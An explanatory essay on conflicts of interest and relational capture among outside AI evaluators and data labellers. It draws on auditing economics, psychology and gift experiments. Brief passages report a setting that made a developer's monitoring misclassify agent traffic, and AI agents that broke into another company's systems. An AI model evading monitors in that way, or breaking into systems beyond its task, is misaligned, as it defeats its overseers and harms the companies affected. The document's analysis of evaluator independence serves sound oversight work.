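# Conflicts of interest and relational capture in AI evaluation and data labelling

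## Who evaluates and labels AI systems, and what they depend on

AI evaluation means testing AI systems, and the companies that build them, to learn what the systems can do, how they behave and whether the safeguards around them work. Data labelling means writing, ranking or grading examples that a company uses to train or test a model. Both rely on human judgement, and the people who judge often deal repeatedly with the same few company employees and depend on them for model access, fees, further contracts or perhaps a future job. People have long asked whether such relationships bias judgements in auditing and inspection, but the question is fairly new in AI.

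A developer is a company that builds and trains AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An evaluator is a person or body that tests a developer's systems or practices and reports the findings. Developers also test their own models, but questions of independence mostly concern outside evaluators, which include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), consulting firms, academics and government institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya. The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

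The terms used in this field do not yet have settled meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "evaluation" for measuring or describing a system or a company, "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic process that gives outsiders assurance. People who do any of these face much the same pressures, so "evaluator" can refer to all of them. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such placement to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

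A labeller is a person who writes, ranks or grades data used to train or test AI systems. A rater is a labeller who compares or scores a model's outputs. Labellers often work through a vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their work to the developer.

### Conflict of interest and relational capture

A person has a conflict of interest when their own stake could sway a judgement they owe to someone else. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if the shares never affect their findings.

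Relational capture is a working term, not an established one, for the drift of a checker's judgement towards the party under scrutiny because of repeated contact, favours, shared circles or hoped-for work, even without a bribe. A conflict of interest can exist without this drift, and the drift can occur in someone with nothing to disclose, such as an evaluator who has no shares and no fee but has eaten lunch with the same engineers for three months. It is also easy to confuse with learning. An evaluator who drops a criticism after talking to staff may have become too lenient or may have found out that the criticism was wrong, and an outsider with only the final report can rarely tell which.

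The size of the drift among AI evaluators is unknown. No published study appears to compare the findings of evaluators who know a developer's staff well with those of evaluators who do not. Such a study would be hard to run because there are few organisations to compare, they typically work under bespoke and confidential contracts, as Brundage and colleagues found, and there is no agreed right answer against which to grade their findings.

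Most of the useful evidence comes from outside AI, because in older trades many auditors, inspectors or doctors make comparable decisions and someone can recheck a sample of them. Findings about how people treat someone who has been kind to them, or who may hire them, plausibly apply to AI too, but the incentives may differ. A financial auditor depends on client fees, whereas METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies and depends on them for access instead.

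### What rests on the judgements

Evaluations inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. If a model proves good at hacking, the developer may restrict what the public can do with it. If it lies or goes beyond its assignment, the developer may postpone the release. The British and American government institutes have already found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the testers had convinced themselves to discount those findings, the flaws might well have reached the public.

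Developers also support their safety claims by citing outside findings in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. A customer or insurer who cannot inspect the model has little other evidence to rely on. Labels shape the model itself. In one common training method, the developer fits a scoring program to raters' choices between pairs of answers, then trains the main model to earn high scores. If the raters share a bias toward confident-sounding answers, the model will tend to produce them.

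Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make evaluation results informative outside the settings of the test. Even a slight bias could matter when methods are this crude, because they leave more to the evaluator's discretion. The evaluator has to decide which failures count, how hard to push the model and how much alarm to put in the summary. A friendly relationship could influence any of those decisions without anyone falsifying a number.

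### How an outside evaluation runs

Outside evaluations of AI systems follow no standard procedure, but they usually begin with an invitation from the developer. The invitation is the first favour an evaluator receives, and the developer can withhold it by doing nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, wrote in a 2025 report that developers engage outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful signal, which in practice leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful. The developer may want someone to check its own tests, try different methods, or lend expertise that its staff lack. In the last case, the outsider works more as additional staff than as a check on the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers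 largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees, though an Illinois law will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and a select few had more. A developer can also provide an early version of the model, a version without its usual refusals, a view of the model's written reasoning, internal documents or free computing power. Each of these improves the evaluator's work, and the developer can offer less of it next time.

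Access also includes the time evaluators get with a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, testing often requires 20 business days or more.

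Developers and evaluators also agree on what the evaluator may examine, what stays confidential, and who may publish what and when. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power at this stage. Charnock and colleagues discuss terms, some already in use and others only proposed, that could make developers more willing to take part. One is an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might well bring in reluctant companies, but it would also give an evaluator who hopes to publish a reason to keep the developer comfortable until publication.

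Evaluators depend on the developer's staff to answer questions that come up during testing. Quick, candid answers can save days of work, and waiting for a slow one can use up an on-site visit. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's AI agents had behaved when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They had to ask how OpenAI had compiled the data and request a fuller set of transcripts than they first received, and they could not query the model involved.

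Close contact with a developer's staff can also help evaluators find problems. At Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who had little contact with the staff would probably not have found it. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may mention to an onsite reviewer, in passing, worries they have never raised with management, although they may also censor themselves when the reviewer is present.

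Last, the developer reads the draft. It can correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues want the right to redact to be narrow, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and telling readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. But a correction and a request for softer wording can arrive in the same batch of comments, from the person who has been answering the evaluator's questions throughout. The developer can clear the draft quickly and thank the evaluator publicly, or it can stall. Later, it decides whom to invite to evaluate the next model.

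### How a labelling job runs

A labelling job starts with the developer's staff writing instructions on what makes an answer helpful, what makes it dangerous, and what to do when the two conflict. A vendor recruits labellers, tests them on sample items and gives work to those who pass. A labeller may write an answer from scratch, choose the better of two, or grade one against a checklist. Reviewers from the vendor or the developer check some of the work and send back comments or rejections. When the vendor's contract ends, the developer renews it, changes it or lets it lapse.

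Developers, vendors and reviewers can all do labellers favours. The developer's staff can explain unusual cases patiently or leave labellers to guess. The vendor can steer a labeller towards better-paid projects. A reviewer can accept a borderline judgement or reject it, and a rejection may lose the labeller pay or a place on the project. The largest favour is renewal of the contract, which reaches labellers through the vendor, and the vendor has its own reasons to keep the developer happy. Labellers who never meet the developer's staff can hardly be influenced by friendship with them, but may be strongly influenced by fear of having their work rejected.

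The definition of a conflict of interest fits labelling awkwardly. An outside evaluator owes an honest judgement to the public or a regulator, but a labeller who grades training data owes it to the developer, who is also the party the labeller has to please. Following the developer's taste is to some extent part of the job. But the developer is misled by its own preferences when it wants to know which answer is better and the labeller reports which one the reviewer seems to like. The same could happen if staff let raters see which of two model versions they prefer.

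Poor labels also harm outsiders when they go into a test that those outsiders rely on. In such cases, labelling and evaluation are hard to separate. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's government institute translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili and built new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models itself. It also notes that people in the Global South do much of the annotation behind AI and have little control over its use.

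### Five ties

Five kinds of ties can connect evaluators and labellers to an AI developer: money, access, career prospects, personal friendship and shared outlook. These ties often occur together, but they should be considered separately because a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

The most familiar form of dependence is financial. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator chosen and paid by a developer has an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. They compare such evaluators to credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and could lose a dissatisfied bank to a competitor. The comparison fits evaluators who charge the developer, but is much less relevant to those who refuse its fees. A firm may also earn money from the developer through another line of business, as Accenture does with Anthropic. For a labeller, pay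 may be the entire relationship.

Evaluators who take no money from developers can still depend on them for access. Adan and colleagues use researcher Meredith Whittaker's term "structural capture" for the unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Some evaluators depend on access less than others. In the comments on Buck's *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a reply on behalf of Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance but would not threaten the organisation's existence. An organisation that mostly analyses public evidence can more easily do without such relationships than one that has to test models before release.

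The prospect of a job with a developer can influence an evaluator even before the developer offers one. The pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths at work. An evaluator may reasonably expect to apply to the developer some day. Labellers are more likely to hope for nearer-term gains, such as more hours or promotion to reviewer.

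Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff need not involve any gain, and they can outlast any contract. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Embedding evaluators in a company gives them more chances to form such friendships. Kalkar and colleagues regard embedded work on a developer's terms as a potential source of capture, while Charnock and colleagues regard it as the only practical way to examine some internal risks. They could both be right, since the same conversations that give evaluators information also build their attachment to staff. Nobody has measured how much attachment comes with the information evaluators gain.

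Evaluators and developers can share an outlook without any contact or exchange of favours. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, and similar schools of thought about what makes AI risky. The resulting bias need not favour the developer. If both groups fear catastrophe, evaluators may report severe findings about bioweapons but give little thought to a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. Replacing one evaluator with another from the same circle would not correct this bias.

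## How repeated dealing could bias a judgement: the theory

A tie to a developer could make an evaluator's findings more lenient in three ways. The evaluator may knowingly trade leniency for favours. They may sincerely believe a verdict that happens to suit them. Or they may have absorbed the developer's way of seeing things from people they like and admire, with nothing to gain from it. These explanations come mainly from economics, psychology and law respectively. All three can be true of the same person, but they imply that different safeguards are worthwhile.

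### Leniency as a trade

Economists usually start from a model in Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published as a journal article in 1986). It describes an organisation with three parties: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. The principal sees the output but cannot tell whether it came from hard work or easy conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds out. When conditions were easy, the agent would rather the principal did not know, and so has a reason to pay the supervisor to keep quiet. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so when the two collude, the supervisor reports having found nothing.

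The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for a damaging report at least as well as the agent would reward silence. These rewards cost money, so the threat of collusion does harm even when nobody colludes.

In AI evaluation, the developer is the agent, the evaluator is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever relies on the report. But in Tirole's model, the principal writes the supervisor's contract and can pay the supervisor more than the agent offers. The public, by contrast, has no contract with an AI evaluator and doesn't pay it for reporting bad news, while the developer controls the evaluator's access and sometimes its fees.

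Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal that is harder to detect. The agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look, so there is never a finding to suppress. In AI evaluation, such a deal might be no more than an understanding that four days of testing are enough. They show that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision costs little and is likely to yield information, but testing a frontier AI model rarely meets those conditions.

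### The arithmetic of favours

Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the agent can hold each other to their bargain. No court would enforce a promise of leniency, but the prospect of future dealings can give both sides a reason to keep the bargain, as a small repeated game shows.

Suppose that in each round, say with each new model, the developer grants the evaluator a favour worth *b*, such as early access. The evaluator then writes a report and can go easy on the developer. Doing so harms the evaluator by an amount *k*, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of exposure. If the evaluator refuses, it avoids *k*, but the favours end for good. The evaluator values a gain in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same gain today, both because it is impatient and because there may be no next round.

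An evaluator who goes easy pays *k* now and gains *b* − *k* in every later round. The weights on those later rounds are *d*, *d*², *d*³ and so on, which add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Leniency therefore pays if

*k* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*b* − *k*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and cancelling the term −*dk* leaves *k* ≤ *db*, or

*d* ≥ *k*/*b*.

With *b* = 10 and *k* = 4, leniency is worthwhile for any evaluator who values the next round at 40% or more of the present one. At *d* = 0.9, the future relationship is worth 9 × 6 = 54, against the 4 that the evaluator would save by being honest. The evaluator goes easy to get the next favour, so the one already received doesn't affect the calculation. (The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt have modelled gifts that create an obligation even when there is no next round.) The developer's side of the bargain is easier to sustain. The developer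 will keep granting favours as long as a lenient report is worth more to it than what it gives up to grant them, and it gives up little by granting early access.

Now suppose that someone draws the evaluator at random each round from a pool of *n*. Any one evaluator can expect to meet the developer in only one future round out of *n*, so the right-hand side shrinks accordingly:

*k* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*b* − *k*)/*n*.

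With the same numbers, leniency is worthwhile if 54/*n* is at least 4, so the bond lasts only in pools of 13 or fewer.

The figure of 13 depends heavily on invented inputs, so it should not be treated as a recommendation. If the evaluator loses 6 instead of 4 by being lenient, the largest pool in which the bond survives falls to 6. If *d* rises to 0.95, it grows to 28. If rounds come a quarter as often, a *d* of 0.9 becomes about 0.66, and the bond survives only in a pool of one or two. Frequent model releases therefore make favours more effective as a means of control, because the wait for the next release is shorter.

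Gossip can undo the protection that a large pool gives. Suppose there are *n* developers and *n* evaluators, paired at random each round. An evaluator now works in every round but meets any particular developer one time in *n*, so an evaluator who refuses that developer still loses 54/*n*. If the developer tells all the others that this evaluator is difficult, and they withdraw their favours too, the evaluator loses the full 54 whatever the size of the pool. Telling a few developers can be enough. With 40 developers, the evaluator loses 1.35 if only the refused developer knows, but 4.05 if two more hear, and leniency then leaves the evaluator better off again.

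Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved a general version of this result. People who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation because cheating one partner brings punishment from others. In one of Kandori's examples, this works even when each person knows only their own experience, because people who have met a cheat can start cheating others until cooperation collapses. Developers are unlikely to punish innocent evaluators in this way, and they hardly need to when they can talk to each other about an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues describe independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and a reputation for being difficult spreads in a small group.

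Talk among outsiders has the opposite effect. If regulators and journalists learn which evaluators are lenient, leniency does those evaluators more harm, and *k* rises. Once *k* exceeds *b*, the condition would require *d* to be greater than one, so no amount of patience can sustain the bargain.

A known last round also changes the result. Suppose both sides know that their tenth round will be the last. When the evaluator writes its tenth report, it has already received that round's favour and has no future favours to lose, so it reports honestly. The developer foresees this and grants no favour in round ten. The evaluator then has no future favour to lose in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In theory, a fixed term therefore prevents the trade entirely.

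That conclusion holds only if each side is certain that the other is coldly calculating. With a little doubt, the two can keep exchanging favours until close to the end. The last report may also not be the last transaction. Suppose the developer hints at a later job for the evaluator, starting one round after the final report. At *d* = 0.9, a job worth 4.5 to the evaluator is enough to make leniency in that report worthwhile, provided the evaluator believes the hint. A term limit therefore needs a cooling-off period, a set time during which the evaluator may not work for the developer.

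### Bias without a bargain

The evaluator in the game above knows what it is doing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that this is not true of most professionals. It uses "moral seduction" to mean a gradual build-up of pressures to slant conclusions, which the person under pressure mostly doesn't notice. Its main case is financial auditing, particularly Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

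The process starts with attention, as people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and look for flaws in evidence that does not. An AI evaluator who would rather not find a problem might rerun a test several times when the result is alarming, but accept a reassuring result without rerunning the test. The evaluator could defend each rerun as good practice.

Past approvals then make it harder to object. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who approves an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. The next year the client goes slightly further, and an objection would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did in earlier years. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what happened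 at Andersen and do not document each step. An AI evaluator could get into the same position if it agreed that a worrying behaviour in one model was a quirk of the test and then saw more of that behaviour in the next model.

Moore and colleagues argue that the threat of a ruined reputation or a lawsuit may not keep auditors honest, because those penalties are distant and uncertain, whereas annoying a client has immediate consequences. People who must choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a bigger one often gamble. Moore and colleagues also point out that a large audit firm can survive the loss of one client, but the partner in charge of that account may fare worse. Similarly, an evaluation organisation with many sources of income could withstand the loss of a developer's business better than an employee who has spent months building a relationship with that developer's staff.

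Making professionals answer for their work can help or hurt, depending on whom they answer to. People who must justify themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to shift towards those views. Moore and colleagues prefer reviewers whom the professional respects as experts and whose opinions are hard to guess. Andersen had an internal standards group that could have filled this role, but the firm's leadership overruled its advice on Enron.

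Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, argue that self-image can keep even intelligent people from noticing their own conflicts of interest. They adapt the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, the limits on how well people can reason, and propose that ethical judgement has systematic limits too. People see themselves as moral, so they expect to resist temptation; as competent, so they trust their own verdicts; and as deserving, so a favour looks like something they have earned. An evaluator may well regard early access as recognition of good work, and to some extent it may be.

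In experiments that Chugh and colleagues cite, about 85% of participants rated themselves as more objective than their average peer, and they still believed this after learning about the illusion. In another study, a lesson on self-serving bias led participants to expect more of it from other people but no more from themselves. These results suggest that training may not solve the problem.

Chugh and colleagues also distinguish visible conflicts of interest, such as an auditor's dependence on a client's fees, from invisible ones. In an invisible conflict, a person favours their own group and experiences this as loyalty or generosity. The evidence for invisible conflicts is weaker, because much of it comes from the Implicit Association Test, a timed word-sorting task. Psychologists have since disputed how well its scores predict behaviour.

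An experiment can separate sincere bias from a deliberate trade by comparing what people say in public with what they privately think. Someone making a deliberate trade should write a lenient report but keep an accurate private estimate. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed both public reports and private estimates, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their own biased assessments. This is good evidence that bias can reach beliefs, but it does not establish that deliberate trades are rare among professionals with careers at stake.

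The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to defend a lucrative system. They may be right about the risks, but their reply is about who bears the burden of proof and doesn't establish how large the bias is. Moore and colleagues had acknowledged that studies disagreed over whether large consulting fees had biased audits at all.

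### Cultural capture

Moral seduction requires a person to have a stake in the outcome, even if they don't notice its effect on them. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) describes an influence that can work without such a stake. He asks why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before 2007. Some may have wanted jobs in finance, but many seem to have genuinely believed that lighter regulation served the public. In what Kwak calls "cultural capture", shared and mostly unspoken ideas about the world give an industry what bribery might have bought.

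This influence can work through identity, status or relationships. People are more likely to adopt a view when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own, look up to, or know socially. Kwak imagines an official meeting a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school as he did, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as his. Any one of these factors could influence him without the others.

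The supporting experiments are mostly about generosity and trust. People sorted into groups on trivial grounds give more money to members of their own group. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted people from their own platoon more, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, researchers gave some participants a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered them more money. None of these people had to judge whether a bank was sound or a model was safe, so Kwak is inferring, plausibly, that the same influences would bias such judgements.

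Kwak also tells a story that should worry supporters of embedded evaluators. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, who replied, "No, I'm one of you." The person actually worked for another regulator that kept staff permanently on site at the biggest banks. One anecdote proves little, but it is what the theory would lead one to expect.

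Identity can also protect a checker. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to arrive with strong views about the environment and expect to stand up to polluters. An AI evaluator who firmly identifies as a watchdog might resist the influence of friendly engineers in the same way. That identity would help less at a company whose engineers also see themselves as guardians of safety.

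The theory's weakness is that it is very hard to test. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and nobody keeps records of social ties such as whose children go to school together. In AI evaluation, researchers could at least give the same model transcripts to evaluators with and without friends at the developer and compare their verdicts.

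### The case for long relationships

Close contact can also help a checker find problems, as it helped METR at Anthropic. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, notes that financial firms know more than their regulators, so regulators need a great deal of contact with the firms' staff to do their job. It says it is hard to tell objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. An article in The Conversation argues that bank supervisors must build close, lasting relationships to share expertise, so some cultural capture is unavoidable.

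Long tenure is particularly useful in AI because an evaluator who tested the previous model knows what the developer promised to fix and can check whether it did. Knowledge of the developer's internal tools and monitoring also stays current longer than knowledge of a single model, which goes out of date within months.

The same calculation applies to trust. Suppose staff tell the evaluator things in confidence that are worth 3 to it each round, and the evaluator could gain 10, once, by betraying a confidence. At *d* = 0.9, future confidences are worth 9 × 3 = 27 to a permanent evaluator, so it stays discreet. In a random pool of three, those confidences are worth only 9, less than the gain from betrayal, so staff would be wise to say nothing. With these numbers, random assignment stops staff from confiding in the evaluator at a much smaller pool size than is needed to stop the trade in favours.

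This probably overstates the drawbacks of rotation, because confidentiality terms in a contract can protect legitimate secrets without repeated dealing, whereas no contract can enforce a promise of leniency. But a contract cannot make an engineer volunteer a worry in informal conversation, and rotation puts that kind of candour most at risk.

Moore and colleagues think that critics exaggerate the loss of knowledge, and they regard a cosy relationship as at least as dangerous as an unfamiliar client. They add that auditors who must leave their clients will care more about their reputation, because they will have to find new ones. This second argument is doubtful, because if clients do the hiring, the reputation that wins new business may be one for leniency, as in the game with gossip. Moore and colleagues also concede that studies of compulsory rotation have conflicting results.

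Moore and colleagues propose that audit firms do only audits. Each firm would serve a client for a fixed period of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss it, and then a different firm would take over. Auditors could not take jobs with the companies they audit, and would produce their own assessments instead of approving the client's. The board's audit committee, not management, would choose the firm. Moore and colleagues do not rely on disclosure, because an adviser may feel freer to give slanted advice once the listener knows about the conflict.

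The table gives the three theories' predictions for these and other remedies in AI evaluation. Some of the remedies would also make it harder for evaluators to learn what they need to know.

| Remedy | If leniency is a trade | If the bias is unconscious | If it is cultural capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Works if the pool is large and developers do not compare notes | Helps, because repeat work is less likely | Does little if the whole pool shares one outlook |
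| Fixed term, then a different organisation | Works if no job or contract follows | Helps, because the newcomer has no earlier verdict to defend | Interrupts friendships but leaves identity and status alone |
| Ban on jobs with the developer | Works against promises of later employment | Helps by removing one stake | Helps a little, because staff are no longer future colleagues |
| Outside body chooses and pays the evaluator | Works for fees, but not if the developer still controls access | Helps by removing one stake | Does little |
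| Heavier penalties for lenient reports | Works by raising the cost of leniency | Does little, because people think they are being fair | Does little |
| Disclosure of ties | Works if readers or regulators act on it | Does little and may backfire | Does little, because an outlook is hard to declare |
| Evaluator forms its own assessment before seeing the developer's | Does little | Works, because people are more careful with their own proposals than with other people's | Helps a little |
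| Second review by people from another background | Works by making exposure more likely | Works if the evaluator cannot guess the reviewers' views | Works better than most other remedies |
| Hiding whose model is under test | Works, because nobody can repay an unknown party | Works if the evaluator cannot guess | Removes the pull of status and friendship, but not shared assumptions |

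## Laboratory experiments on gifts and on rotating partners

In the repeated-game account, an evaluator goes easy on a developer to earn the next favour, so a one-off favour should have no effect. Economists can test that prediction in a laboratory, where they control who meets whom and what each person learns. Some experiments measure how people behave after a small gift from a stranger. Others let one person bribe another, and compare pairs who stay together with pairs who change every round. None of the experiments involved AI evaluators, and most participants were students.

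### A gift from a stranger

In *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012), students in Munich played four roles. A decision maker chose one of two products on behalf of a client, and two producers competed for the sale. The decision maker earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round and was told to choose whatever was best for the client. The producer who made the sale earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing.

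Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two amounts with equal probability. In one round, one product paid 5 or 15 tokens and the other paid 13 or 19, so a decision maker needed no expertise to see that the second was better. In other rounds, the two products had the same average payout and differed only in how far apart the two amounts were, so a decision maker could defend either choice.

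At the start of each round, the experimenters gave one of the two producers an extra token, which the producer could keep or pass to the decision maker. If the producer passed it on, the experimenters doubled it, so she received two tokens, a tenth of her wage. She could not refuse the gift and did not have to return it. She learned whether the producer had given it, saw both products and then chose between them.

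The experiment's design removes two ordinary reasons to reward a gift. First, a gift can carry information, since a producer with a good product may be more willing to spend money promoting it. Producers therefore had to decide whether to give a gift before they knew what their product was. Second, a decision maker may reward a gift in the hope of getting more. So the experimenters anonymously re-matched everyone after each of the 20 rounds, and never told producers which product a decision maker had chosen. Producers saw only their total earnings at the end, so a decision maker could ignore a gift without losing anything and without any other player finding out.

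In a separate baseline, nobody could give gifts and the instructions never mentioned them. These decision makers made the clients' preferred choice 92% of the time, so the task itself was not hard. The table shows how often decision makers chose the product of the producer who had the chance to give a gift. The baseline column covers the same products in the same rounds.

| Possible giver's product compared with its rival | No gifts possible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
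|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 34.2% | 67.9% | 21.2% |
| 2 tokens better on average | 91.7% | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| Equal on average | 41.7% | 85.3% | 26.2% |
| 2 tokens worse on average | Under 10% | 47.1% | Almost never |
| 6 tokens worse on average | Under 10% | 48.6% | Almost never |

(The overall baseline figure is 34% instead of half because the possible giver's product was better in only four rounds and worse in ten.)

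A gift of two tokens doubled the giver's chance of a sale. When the giver's product was 6 tokens worse, as in the example above, nearly half of the decision makers still bought it for their client. The gift also had a large effect when the products were equal on average and there was no clearly right answer. An AI evaluator deciding how much alarm to express in a summary is probably closer to this second situation.

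When the producer who could give the token had the better product but kept the token, the share of decision makers who chose that product fell from 92% to 56%, so clients got the worse product more often. A developer that offers less access than an evaluator expected might likewise get a report that is too harsh, so a critical report doesn't prove that the evaluator was independent.

These figures come from only 24 decision makers in the gift condition and 12 in the baseline. The study later grew from 356 students to 740, according to *You owe me*, Romagnoli's (2017) summary for the American Economic Association. The main result held in the journal version (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), but some of the effects were smaller. In the online appendix, Malmendier and Schmidt report that a two-token gift raised the giver's share by about 29 percentage points, compared with 34 in the earlier data.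 For products that were 6 tokens worse, the increase was 27 points, down from about 40.

### Did they know?

The Munich students noticed the pressures that biased them, whereas according to the moral seduction theory, professionals mostly don't. At the end of the experiment, Malmendier and Schmidt asked the decision makers how often they had chosen the product their client would have wanted, and paid them for accurate answers. Their average estimate was 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. Their average estimate for other decision makers was a little lower, at 57.9%.

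About 63% of participants strongly agreed that the gifts had influenced them, and 21% denied it. Of those who admitted being influenced, two thirds said they liked the giver better than the other producer, about half said the giver deserved the sale, and only a fifth said they felt obliged to buy. They also recognised that the gift was meant to influence them. On a scale from 1 (fully agree) to 6 (do not agree at all), they gave an average answer of 1.42 to the statement that the producer wanted to influence them and 3.92 to the statement that the producer wanted to be nice.

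So awareness is not enough to stop people from returning a favour. This doesn't refute the theory of unconscious bias, because the gift in the experiment was unusually easy to see. Every round began with a message about whether the producer had given a gift, and the better product was often obvious. An evaluator who gets quick answers from a helpful engineer for six weeks receives no such message.

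### A model in which gifts create a bond

Standard economic theories of generosity do not predict these results. An altruist who wanted the largest total payoff would ignore the gift and choose the product that was better for the client, because the choice between producers only shifts 16 tokens from one to the other. Someone who disliked inequality would do the same, since the decision maker already earned at least as much as anyone else and could narrow the gap only by helping the client.

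The gift was no evidence of kindness, because a completely selfish producer would have given it too. This weakens another explanation, that people reward kindness. The gift cost the producer one token and a sale was worth 16, so giving was profitable if it raised the chance of a sale by more than 1 in 16, or 6.25 percentage points. Compared with withholding the gift, giving it raised that chance by 47 points.

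Malmendier and Schmidt propose instead that a gift changes how much the recipient cares about the giver. In their model, the decision maker's satisfaction *U* is her own payoff *m* plus everyone else's payoffs, each multiplied by a weight *a*:

*U* = *m* + *a*(giver) × *m*(giver) + *a*(rival) × *m*(rival) + *a*(client) × *m*(client)

In this model, the weights depend on how each person has behaved compared with what the decision maker expected, whereas most models treat them as fixed. Doing more for her than she expected raises a producer's weight, and doing less lowers it.

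Suppose she starts with the same weight *a* for all three, and the gift multiplies the giver's weight by *g*. Choosing the giver's product moves 16 tokens from the rival to the giver and costs the client *D* tokens. She favours the giver if 16*ga* is greater than 16*a* + *Da*. The *a* cancels, which leaves

*g* > 1 + *D*/16.

If the giver's product is 6 tokens worse, *g* has to exceed 1.375 for her to buy it, so she will choose the worse product for her client if the gift makes her care about the giver about 38% more than before. This holds however much or little she cares about other people in general, because *a* cancels out.

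The result changes if she is spending her own money, because the loss *D* then comes out of her own payoff at full weight. The condition becomes *g* > 1 + *D*/(16*a*). If she values other people's money at a tenth of her own, the gift has to multiply the weight she puts on the giver's money by more than 4.75.

Malmendier and Schmidt also ran the experiment with no client and no fixed wage, so the decision maker kept whatever her chosen lottery paid. A gift still raised the giver's share, to 54.8%. But when the giver's product was 6 tokens worse, fewer than 5% of decision makers bought it for themselves, although almost half had bought it for a client. The appendix to the later version of the paper reports that gap as 34 points, but the evidence for it is weaker once the analysis allows for students in the same session behaving alike (p = 0.079).

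An AI evaluator is in a similar position, because customers and the public bear most of the harm if a lenient report lets a dangerous flaw through. Unlike the students, who had no reputation to lose, the evaluator may also harm its own reputation.

Malmendier and Schmidt built the model to explain results that other theories could not, so its fit with those results is unsurprising. Their further treatments are a better test of the model, and also test the usual remedies.

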